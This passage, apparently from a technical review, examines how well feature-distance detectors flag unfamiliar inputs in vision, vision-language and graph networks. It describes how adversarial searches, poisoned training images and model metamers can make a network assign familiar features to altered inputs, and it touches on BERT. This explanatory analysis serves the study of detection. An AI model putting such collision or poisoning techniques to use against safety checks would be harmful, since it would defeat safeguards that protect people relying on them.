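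The oracle's score estimates the best achievable performance but is not a mathematical limit, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary. If familiar features form a tight cluster and unfamiliar ones form a ring around it, distance from the center separates them perfectly, but no flat boundary can. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the oracle's remaining error irreducible and conclude that no feature method can avoid it. Still, the best of six standard detectors consistently scored below the oracle in the experiments, so the detectors failed to use information that even a simple classifier could.

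To find the cause of that gap, Li and colleagues next ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

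A simple calculation shows why irrelevant features weaken detection so much. Suppose familiar inputs have independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ only in the mean of one feature, which is 4. A detector that uses just this feature has an AUROC of about 0.995. Now add 999 features that have the same distribution for both groups. The squared Mahalanobis distance of familiar inputs averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The average for unfamiliar inputs is only 16 higher, and the AUROC falls to about 0.60. The variation in familiar data doesn't indicate which directions will distinguish unfamiliar inputs.

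Which directions are useful also depends on the unfamiliar images. ImageNet-OOD is a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. For one vision transformer, keeping the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those photographs but worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist images, which show plants and animals. An engineer therefore needs to know what kinds of unfamiliar images to expect before choosing the directions.

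Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, and in a two-dimensional plot the dog features almost entirely overlapped the cat features. The network may still have retained the difference between cats and dogs, since a poorly weighted distance could also produce such a low score, and the plot leaves out most of the features.

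Rozumnyi and colleagues found strong evidence of poor weighting in another kind of network. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text and can compute the similarity between a photograph and a written label. One type of detector uses a list of known class names and a second list of names for things outside those classes. It computes

s(x) = K / (K + N)

where K is the sum of exp(similarity / 0.01) over the known names and N is the same sum over the outside names. A low s(x) marks the image as unfamiliar. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.33 to "Denison barb", and no other name matters. If "Denison barb" is on the outside list, s(x) is about 0.05 and the detector rejects the image. If the outside list contains no matching name, s(x) is close to 1 and the detector accepts it.

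Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on the 655 hard images. When the outside list contained the correct names, the models wrongly accepted 13.8% of the images on average, and the best model accepted 6.0%. Without an outside list, the best detector for each model accepted 77.8% on average. A list of close relatives generated by a language model reduced this to 58.6%. The models' features therefore contained most of the information needed to reject the images, but the detectors could use it only when they were given the right names.

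This result fits Li and colleagues' point about irrelevant directions, but for networks with very broad training, it weakens their point about missing information. Learning from captions about many kinds of fish favors features that distinguish a ray from a barb, whereas the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no comparable training to distinguish dogs from cats.

### Larger networks and other remedies

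Li and colleagues accept that larger networks with more varied training data generally do better, but performance improves slowly when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. In their tests of 12 networks, even the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD with the largest DINOv2 model, and the best usable detector did substantially worse. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results show the same pattern. DINOv3-7B has about 260 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, and its error rate on NINCO was 18.1%, compared with 59.4% for ResNet-50. On the 655 hard images, the rate fell only from 80.2% to 64.4%.

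Part of the benefit comes from networks having already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that performance on ImageNet-OOD jumped among those first trained on ImageNet-21k. The ImageNet-OOD photographs come from this larger collection, which has many more classes. EVA02-L also trained on ImageNet-21k, so its 18.8% error rate on ImageNet-OOD is not a fair guide to how it would handle classes it had not seen.

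Developers can also use outlier exposure, which adds a set of outside images to the training data and trains the network to assign equal probability to every class for each of them. Li and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most unfamiliar sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outside images used in training. The network also lost more than 10% of its accuracy on changed versions of familiar things, such as blurred photographs or the same classes from another collection. A system trained this way may stop or ask for help unnecessarily, because it has learned to give low confidence to images it could have handled.

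Adding a "something else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network placed bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Modeling the familiar data more accurately doesn't reliably help either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a bell curve centered at 0, and unfamiliar data follow the same curve centered at 2. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model centered far below 0 ranks higher numbers as stranger and reaches about 0.92. The accurate model does worse because it also flags numbers far below 0, which are more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar.

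The same effect appeared with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance, fitted to ResNet-50's features. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the model described familiar images less accurately, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Although it had trained only on ImageNet, it could often reconstruct texture photographs accurately, so its reconstruction error detected these unfamiliar images very poorly.

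Results on NINCO show that, in broadly trained networks, a simple distance can reject most unfamiliar photographs. Li and colleagues conclude that using supervised classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally flawed, but their evidence supports this only for networks trained on a few narrow classes, which may never learn the necessary features.

### Each network misses different changes

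*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) compared distances across several networks and kinds of change. The Mahalanobis results below use a ResNet-50 classifier trained on the familiar set. The nearest-neighbor results use DINOv2 and the vision-language model CLIP, both without further training, and measure the distance from each image to its 50th-nearest familiar image. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and the corrupted set contains CIFAR-10 images altered by changes such as blur or noise. All figures are AUROCs.

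| Familiar set | Unfamiliar set | Mahalanobis, ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbor, DINOv2 | Nearest neighbor, CLIP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.981 | 0.867 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.772 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.483 | 0.930 | 0.699 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.884 | 0.881 | 0.734 |
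| CIFAR-100 | Faces | 0.282 | 0.909 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis distance almost perfectly detected corrupted images when the network had trained on CIFAR-10. When the network had trained on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.483, slightly worse than guessing. For faces the AUROC was 0.282, and at the usual threshold the detector accepted 99.8% of them as familiar.

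Bhuyan attributes the 0.483 score to overlap between the two collections, which both contain vehicles and animals. Overlap can't be the full explanation, because DINOv2 scored 0.930 on the same two collections. For the faces, Bhuyan suggests that 100 separate class clusters no longer form a coherent boundary around objects, but he didn't test this.

DINOv2 separated different kinds of object well, but its nearest-neighbor rule accepted 74.6% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images at the usual threshold. Its developers designed it to be insensitive to such corruption. This helps it recognize a blurred truck, but can also keep the system from detecting blur that should make it ask a person.

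Since the networks miss different kinds of unfamiliar images, Bhuyan combined CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary ResNet-50. He fitted a density model to each network's features and used it to calculate the share of familiar images that are at least as unusual as the test image. The combined detector uses the smallest of these shares, so a single network can flag an image as unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC was at least 0.94 for house numbers, CIFAR-100, corrupted images and textures. Removing any one network reduced the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.13 on the kind of change that network detected best.

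Combining detectors this way also adds false alarms. If three independent detectors each reject 5% of familiar images, together they reject about 14%. To bring the total back to 5%, each detector can reject only about 1.7% of familiar images, which makes it less sensitive to unfamiliar ones. On house numbers, the combination scored 0.951, compared with 0.977 for the CLIP density model alone. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the combination fell to 0.806 on house numbers, so using several networks didn't guarantee that one would detect the change.

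Detection may also depend on how developers shape the features during training. Center loss is an added penalty that pulls each image's features toward the average for its class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found slightly worse outlier detection with the penalty. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.9366 with center loss and 0.9483 without it, although classification accuracy was slightly higher with it. Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less space between classes and distort the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance relies on.

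The evidence for this is weak. Ray compared the versions with and without center loss using a single random starting point. Five runs with center loss varied by about 0.0085, so the difference of 0.0117 may be partly luck. The final score also came from a small additional network that had trained on house numbers and random noise, and the test included both kinds of image. On the CIFAR-100 classes, which that network had not trained on, the AUROC was higher without center loss (0.9079) than with it (0.8955).

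A feature distance's score on one trained network may not hold for another, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. In Ray's baseline results, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 0.607 for a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, while Bhuyan reported 0.957 for the same two image sets. Ray used a smaller network that classified only 87% of CIFAR-10 correctly.

### Sampling unfamiliar images instead of searching for them

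All these tests estimate an average over images that someone collected, and that average can vary widely between collections. EVA02-L's error rate, for example, ranges from 1.2% on plants to 65.0% on the mislabeled ImageNet photographs. Even a perfect score would not rule out rare failures. If a detector rejected all 655 images in a random sample, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.46% at the 95% confidence level.

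A detector that accepts 1.2% of unfamiliar inputs may be acceptable when inputs arrive at random, but not when a process tries many candidates and keeps one that passes. A process that draws 100 unfamiliar inputs independently has about a 70% chance of finding at least one that the detector accepts. An optimizer can also use each attempt to choose a better one, and it can construct images unlike any in a collection of photographs. The acceptance rate on sampled photographs therefore puts no upper limit on how often such a search succeeds.

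## Inputs built to match a network's features, and what people see in them

Researchers can create collisions instead of waiting for one to appear in a test set. They start with one image and adjust its pixels step by step until a trained network computes nearly the same features for it as for another image.

### Photographs with another photograph's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from two photographs, a source and a guide. They searched for an image I that stays close to the source in its pixels but matches the guide in its features:

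minimize ‖φ(I) − φ(I_g)‖², keeping every color value of I within δ of its value in I_s

Here I_s is the source and I_g is the guide. Color values run from 0 to 255, and δ was usually 10, so no value could change by more than about 4% of the range. The researchers inspected the altered images themselves but didn't run a formal test with viewers. They thought the images looked like the source, and they found none in which they could see the guide.

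Most of the measurements come from the 4,096-feature next-to-last layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Sabour and colleagues found that the altered image's feature distance from the guide averaged 32% of the source's distance with δ = 5 and 12% with δ = 10. At the second convolutional layer, which is much closer to the pixels, the figure was still 66%. The match was closest in the late layers, where engineers normally measure feature distance.

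Whether 12 units is close depends on how far apart ordinary images are. The altered image was typically much closer to its guide than other images of the guide's class were to their own nearest neighbors. A nearest-neighbor rule with k = 1 needs a threshold loose enough to accept most ordinary images, so it would usually accept the altered image too if the guide is a training image. With larger k, the other neighbors also matter. In a test with 100 random pairs, 71% of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbors as their guide, and 95% shared at least two of them. For GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, the figures were 87% and 100%.

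A point can be close to its neighbors and still stand out among them, so Sabour and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they fitted a Gaussian model centered on the guide to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbors, and calculated how likely the altered image was under that model. The other compared the directions from a point to its neighbors in feature space, which are more alike when the point lies outside the group than when it lies inside. By both measures, the altered images looked like ordinary members of the guide's neighborhood. Adversarial examples built only to produce a wrong label did not fit the Gaussian model around their nearest neighbor.

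These results suggest that a Mahalanobis distance at the same layer would also have trouble separating the altered images from real ones. They aren't conclusive, because the Gaussian model covered a few neighbors instead of whole classes, and the researchers didn't set a threshold for familiarity.

The altered images had less effect on networks they weren't built for. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of them, but usually not as the guide's class. A second network would therefore often not place the image near the guide, which is a reason to combine several networks, as Bhuyan did. However, Sabour and colleagues targeted one network at a time, so their results don't show how hard it would be to match the guide in two networks at once.

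These near-collisions also occur in CaffeNet with random weights, so part of the problem may come from the network's architecture. At the next-to-last layer with δ = 10, the ratio was again 0.12 with random weights that had a special orthogonal structure, and 0.26 with ordinary random weights. The search often failed on handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, because it needed changes so large that the guide became visible. It also often failed at CaffeNet's next-to-last layer after the network was trained further on photographic styles. The claim that almost any image can take on almost any other image's features therefore applies to large natural photographs in the networks tested.

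*Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) describes a kind of data poisoning in which an attacker contributes a training image that looks like one class but is built to have nearly the same features as a particular image from another class. A person who checks the training set sees nothing wrong, because the label fits what the image shows. The network learns to associate that label with those features, so it may also apply the label to the other image, which nobody has altered. A nearest-neighbor rule with k = 1 has the same weakness, since one added training image can make everything near its features count as familiar.

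### Swapping the part of an image that a classifier doesn't use

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, constructed collisions by calculation instead of search. Their invertible network turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and running it backward recovers the image exactly. The classifier computes class probabilities from only a few of these numbers, the logits (10 for handwritten digits and 1,000 for ImageNet).

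The researchers combined the network outputs that the classifier uses from one image with the outputs it ignores from another, then ran the network backward to find the image that produces that combination. For example, suppose an input is two numbers (a, b), the network outputs a + b and a − b, and the classifier uses only the sum. The input (3, 1) gives 4 and 2, and (1, 5) gives 6 and −4. Combining the first input's sum, 4, with the second input's difference, −4, and solving for a and b gives (0, 4). The classifier can't distinguish this new input from (3, 1) because both have a sum of 4.

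Jacobsen and colleagues first tried this on a geometry problem. The network classified points in 100 dimensions by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

A classifier can reach perfect accuracy here without measuring a point's whole distance from the center. Suppose it sums the squares of only the first 40 coordinates. For random points on the inner sphere, this sum averages 0.4 and can't exceed 1. On the outer sphere, it averages 40 and practically never falls below 1. A cutoff at 1 classifies random points correctly, but it also assigns a point on the outer sphere, at distance 10 from the center, to the inner sphere if the point's first 40 coordinates are zero. Jacobsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which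 trained networks ignored up to 60% of the coordinates in this problem and still had almost perfect accuracy.

With handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the combined image mostly looked like the image that supplied the unused numbers, but its class scores were exactly those of the other image. The ImageNet network had an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, so the result doesn't come from an unusually weak classifier. As with the altered photographs, the evidence about appearance comes from the published images rather than a test with viewers.

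Jacobsen and colleagues call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. The network's output stays the same even though the image shows something else, whereas an ordinary adversarial example changes the output without changing what the image shows. Researchers have since built invariance-based examples against networks trained to resist small perturbations, and have found collisions between texts.

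Jacobsen and colleagues also tested ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet network, to check that the problem wasn't limited to invertible networks. They again found images whose logits matched those of an image with quite different content, but only approximately.

Equal logits are limited evidence against feature distances, because two images with the same logits may still be far apart in feature distance. In the invertible network, the combined image has the same logits as the original but different unused numbers, so a distance over the whole output would detect the swap. The exact result therefore defeats only scores computed from the logits, such as the top class probability. In ResNet-152, a linear layer computes the 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. The altered photographs from Sabour and colleagues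 are more direct evidence about feature distances because they match the features themselves, though only approximately.

### Information about the label that goes unused

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the excessive invariance partly to the cross-entropy loss. If z_s stands for the used numbers and z_n for the unused ones, the information that an image x carries about its label y splits into two parts:

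I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information about the label that the unused numbers add once the used ones are known. Suppose the label carries 1 bit, and color and shape each reveal it. If the used numbers record only color, they already contain the full bit, so the last term is zero and the network can minimize the loss without using shape. If color later stops matching the label, the classifier can only guess, although shape still reveals the label. In one of the researchers' networks, a new classifier trained on only the unused numbers predicted the label better than the original classifier did.

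Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds a second classifier trained to predict the label from the unused numbers. The main network learns to make that classifier fail, which pushes label information into the used numbers. The researchers prove that if the unused numbers carry no information about the label, the used ones retain all the label information after a change in the data. The proof assumes that the change doesn't make the unused numbers more informative about the label, and that knowing the unused numbers doesn't make the used ones more informative about it.

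On handwritten digits, the new loss worked as intended, and exchanging the unused numbers now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The researchers then tested the loss on training digits with an additional clue to the label, either a single pixel whose position gave away the digit or a background texture. At test time they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. All the networks had error rates below 1% while the clues were available.

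| Network and training loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports improvements of up to 38 percentage points, but this figure compares the invertible network with the ResNet. Within the invertible network, the new loss reduced the error by about 22 points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test. Even with the new loss, removing one pixel caused the network to misclassify about a third of the digits.

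The loss also wouldn't help with the poisoned burrito. The toxin level predicts nothing in the training data, so the network could leave it among the unused numbers without penalty.

### Asking people to name the images

In color vision, metamers are lights with different spectra that look the same to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to vision and hearing networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and changed it until its features at one stage of a network matched those of a natural image or sound. Every later stage then matched too, because the network computes them all from that one. The researchers repeated this at several stages of each network and asked people to name what they saw or heard.

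To be kept, a metamer had to match its original's features more closely, on each of three measures, than would be expected from a million random pairs of training examples. The network also had to give it the same label as the original. The first requirement is fairly strict. An ImageNet image's nearest neighbor is its best match among about 1.3 million others, so a metamer had to match its original roughly as well as a nearest neighbor does.

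The image experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as dog, chair and airplane. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time, and people in an earlier laboratory version named 89% of natural photographs correctly. The 12 online experiments included 270 participants, all of whom had passed checks of comprehension and attention. In six experiments with sound, 120 participants heard two-second clips of speech and chose the middle word from 793 options.

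Early-stage metamers from most networks closely resembled the original, and people could name them. People's accuracy fell for metamers from later stages and was near chance for those from the last stages, although the networks still classified them correctly. This happened in all ten standard image networks, five of which had been trained on especially large datasets. Many late-stage images looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern, so the images did not consistently resemble some other category. The result was the same for the two speech networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

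Feather and colleagues also tested possible explanations for the unrecognizable metamers. People could rarely recognize late-stage metamers from four networks trained without labels, so training on labels isn't the sole cause. Metamers were no more recognizable when they came from networks trained to rely less on texture, or from networks that coped well with line drawings, silhouettes or corrupted photographs. A network's accuracy on unusual but natural inputs is therefore a poor guide to which other inputs produce the same features in it.

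The result means that an image can look like noise to people while its late features nearly match those of a dog photograph. A familiarity rule would probably accept such an image without human review, though a person would immediately see that something was wrong. A camera would rarely produce such an image by accident.

### Which training makes metamers easier to recognize

Adversarial training made metamers significantly easier for people to recognize in all the image networks that Feather and colleagues tried. This method alters training images to mislead the network, then trains it to classify them correctly anyway. Training with random changes of the same size did not bring the same benefit. Even with adversarial training, people recognized metamers from late stages less often than natural photographs. With only 16 categories to choose from, people can do better than chance even on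 badly distorted images, so the scores overstate how well the metamers preserved the original content.

In the speech networks, the benefit was larger when the researchers altered the cochleagram, a representation of sound by frequency and time, than when they altered the sound wave.

Resistance to adversarial examples did not explain the improvement. Across all 26 image networks, resistance and recognizability correlated at 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters modeled on the visual cortex. The two resisted adversarial examples about equally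 well, including images built to match another image's features, but people recognized the smoothing network's metamers much more often. A network that resists one kind of constructed collision therefore may not resist the others.

Adding a preference for smooth images to the search also made metamers easier to recognize, though less so than adversarial training did. This preference changes which images the search finds but not the network, so the noise-like images still have the same features as the original image.

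### Metamers shown to other networks

Feather and colleagues showed late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 to 28 other networks, which generally failed to recognize them. The other networks did better on metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of the image networks, how often other networks recognized the metamers correlated strongly with how often people did. Much of what makes these metamers unrecognizable therefore seems to be specific to the network that produced them, so a detector using another network might reject them.

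Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, built metamers for several networks at once by switching between the networks during the search. They matched features at roughly 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth and tested whether about 25 other classifiers could recognize the metamers. On average, the classifiers recognized 42% of the metamers matched at roughly 80% depth, compared with less than 20% in most of the researchers' earlier experiments.

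The improvement depended on the type of network. Metamers built for a group of convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, remained recognizable at the latest stage, while those built for a group of ordinary vision transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other classifiers often failed to recognize. Lukas and colleagues conclude that metamers from convolutional networks are closer to human vision, but they rely on the other classifiers and nine measures of image quality rather than tests with people. The earlier correlation between human and network recognition gives this some support.

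These results suggest that requiring a match in several convolutional networks rules out many of the strange images that would match in one of them. They are weaker evidence about Bhuyan's combined detector because it includes the transformer DINOv2. The search also didn't try to make the metamers look different from the original, and one that did might find joint matches that people wouldn't recognize.

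Lukas and colleagues built metamers for networks ranging from AlexNet, published in 2012, to ConvNeXt, published in 2022. They replicated the finding that late-stage metamers of single networks are hard to recognize, and extended it to newer designs than AlexNet and ResNet-50. They didn't test image networks released in 2025 or 2026, such as DINOv3. The original experiments with altered photographs and swapped variables used networks from 2018 or earlier, so their exact numbers may not apply to current networks.

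### Collisions in graphs

In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for metamers in networks that process graphs, which are collections of items joined by links. In Cora, one of their five datasets, the items are scientific papers, the links are citations, and each paper's data is a list of the words it contains. A graph neural network computes an item's features by combining the item's data with data from the items linked to it.

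The researchers kept the links fixed, started with random data for each item, and matched the activations at the network's first layer. With one standard network on Cora, the cosine similarity between the new and original word lists was only 0.114, which for lists of equal length means they shared about 11% of their words. The network still assigned 96.4% of the papers to the same class as the originals. Other designs gave less extreme results. On PubMed, another citation dataset, a transformer-based network gave 99.8% of the items the same label as the originals at a similarity of 0.427.

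Xu and colleagues explain why there are so many metamers with a calculation that also applies to other smooth networks. Let d be the number of input values and r the number of independent directions in which a tiny input change affects the features. In the other d − r independent directions, a tiny change has no effect, to a first approximation. At the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, r can't exceed 2,048, so at any ordinary image, tiny changes in at least 148,480 of the 150,528 independent directions leave the features nearly unchanged. Widening the hidden layer can raise r. When Xu and colleagues widened it in four graph networks, changes in the input and changes in the predicted classes agreed more often.

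They used cosine similarity as a stand-in for human judgment instead of asking people to judge the graphs. This is a weak substitute because two papers on the same subject can use different words. They also retrained networks on PubMed metamers made by other networks and tested them on the original data, and the results suggest that the metamers kept much of the useful information. The text describes severe failures in some combinations, but the lowest accuracy reported is 71.1%, for a network that reached 75.8% when trained on the original data.

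When Xu and colleagues changed the links instead of the data for each item, the search failed to find metamers. Even graphs with almost the same structure as the original kept only about 80% of the predicted classes. The researchers conclude that such metamers don't exist for the two networks they tested, but a failed search can't establish that. A ring of six identical items and two separate triangles of the same items are a simple counterexample. Every item in both graphs has two identical neighbors, so a standard graph network computes the same features for all of them. Such collisions may be rare in real data, where the items usually differ.

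### People have metamers too

A person's failure to recognize a network's metamer shows that the two have different invariances, but people could still have strange invariances of their own. To build metamers for a network, researchers need its internal numbers and a way to calculate how each pixel affects them, and they can't get either for a human brain. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that each person might have invariances that other people don't share. They argue against treating such invariances as unavoidable because changes in training and architecture reduced them in networks, though this is indirect evidence about people.

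The experiments also used an easier test than the one in color vision, where two colors are metamers only if a person can't tell them apart. A network's metamer passed if people could name its category. Networks trained for one task would almost certainly fail the stricter test, even if they shared every human invariance relevant to that task. But passing the easier test proves little, because a network that copied its input unchanged would also pass, since its metamers would be the original images.

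Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, found metamers for people by asking them directly. They tracked the eyes of 45 participants looking at photographs of scenes. After a participant had looked at between one and ten places, an image generator built a new version of the scene from detailed DINOv2 features of those places and a blurred version of everything else. Five seconds later, the participant saw either the original or the new version for 0.2 seconds and judged whether it was the same scene. Participants accepted many of the generated scenes as the original. When the generator used the places where they had actually looked, similarity in meaning was the strongest predictor of this mistake.

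These human metamers depend on brief viewing and memory, so they aren't directly comparable to a network's metamers, whose features nearly match however long one looks. But they show that people can miss real differences between scenes, so matching human vision would not be enough to make a feature distance safe. For example, a poisoned burrito and a harmless one can look identical to a person, and a network with the same visual invariances would accept both.

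## Training networks to preserve distances between inputs

One response to collisions is to train the network so that inputs far apart can't end up with nearly the same features. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this problem feature collapse, meaning that the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as training data. In their example, an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, usually within a few units of zero. Apart from a little noise, the label depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier therefore ignores x₂ and treats (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), although no training example has x₂ anywhere near 1000.

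Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ measures, even though the training data are the same either way. A value of 1000 is alarming if x₂ is a medical reading, but the network is right to ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

The proposed repair is the bi-Lipschitz condition, which for some constants 0 < L₁ < L₂ requires that any two inputs satisfy

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

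The left side prevents feature collapse. If L₁ is 0.5, two inputs that are 4 apart must have features at least 2 apart. The right side limits how much small changes in the input, such as camera noise, can change the features. If L₂ is 3, the features of the same two inputs can be at most 12 apart. Unlike Jacobsen and colleagues' independence loss, the condition covers every change in the input, whether or not it carries information about the label.

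### Gradient penalties and spectral normalization

In deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed, each class has a center in feature space. The network scores an input for class c by

K_c = exp(−d_c² / 2σ²)

where d_c measures the distance from the input's features to the center and σ sets the scale. With σ = 0.1, the score is 0.61 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.01 at a distance of 0.3. An input that scores low for every class counts as unfamiliar.

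To discourage collapse, training adds a penalty that grows as the length of the gradient of the summed scores moves away from 1 in either direction. This gradient measures how fast the sum changes with the input. On a simple two-dimensional problem, penalizing only gradients longer than 1 left the network confident far from the data. A function that gives every input the same output has a gradient of zero, so it avoids that one-sided penalty.

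Even the two-sided penalty doesn't guarantee a lower bound. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty, but it maps (1, 1000) and (1, 0) to the same output. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation of why the penalty helps speculative.

In DUQ's experiments, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, but lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. Without the penalty, DUQ did worse than an ordinary classifier, which scored 0.906, so much of the gain made up for that deficit. On an easier pair of image sets, a weak penalty raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but a stronger one lowered it to 0.932.

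The gradient penalty was also hard to use with larger networks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes failed attempts to train DUQ with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Training succeeded after the researchers replaced the penalty with spectral normalization and chose the other settings carefully.

Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, applied it to networks made of residual blocks, which compute f(x) = x + g(x). After each training step, they estimate the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scale the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit. If g can stretch distances by a factor of at most α, and α is below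 1, then

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) ‖x − x′‖

If α is 0.5 and two inputs are 4 apart, their values under g are at most 2 apart. Adding g can therefore reduce the distance by at most 2, so the outputs are at least 2 apart. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the constants multiply. After ten such blocks, the lower constant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the outputs for the same two inputs are only guaranteed to be at least about 0.004 apart.

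Liu and colleagues combined spectral normalization with a Gaussian process output layer, which becomes less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. They call the combination a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). In one test, they trained the language model BERT to recognize requests for 150 services and measured how well it detected requests outside that list. The AUROC was 0.897 for the ordinary model, 0.922 with spectral normalization alone, 0.941 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.969 with both.

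In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues kept the normalization but dropped the special output layer. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalization and then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. It treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under all of these distributions. This is close to the Mahalanobis rule of Lee and colleagues, except that each class has its own covariance matrix and the network is trained with spectral normalization.

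The comparison of methods used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged AUROCs over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary network, entropy of class probabilities | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
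| Five ordinary networks combined | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU roughly matched five combined networks with a fraction of the computation, while DUQ did worse than the ordinary network on all three sets. The table doesn't show how much of DDU's advantage came from the constraint, since DDU also uses a different score from the ordinary network. Mukhoti and colleagues note that residual connections alone may make a network more sensitive to its input. On ImageNet-O, a difficult set of images outside ImageNet's classes, DDU reached only 0.594 with ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider network.

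Later results were less favorable. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, reran the methods with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. DDU scored 0.820, DUQ and SNGP both about 0.845, and the ordinary network 0.803. Their networks classified about 88% of CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 96% for most of those in the table, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The order of the methods also changed, so it is hard to name a best one. The software library presented in *probly* (2026) includes both DUQ and DDU and still describes DDU's features as "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

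### Networks that shrink their input

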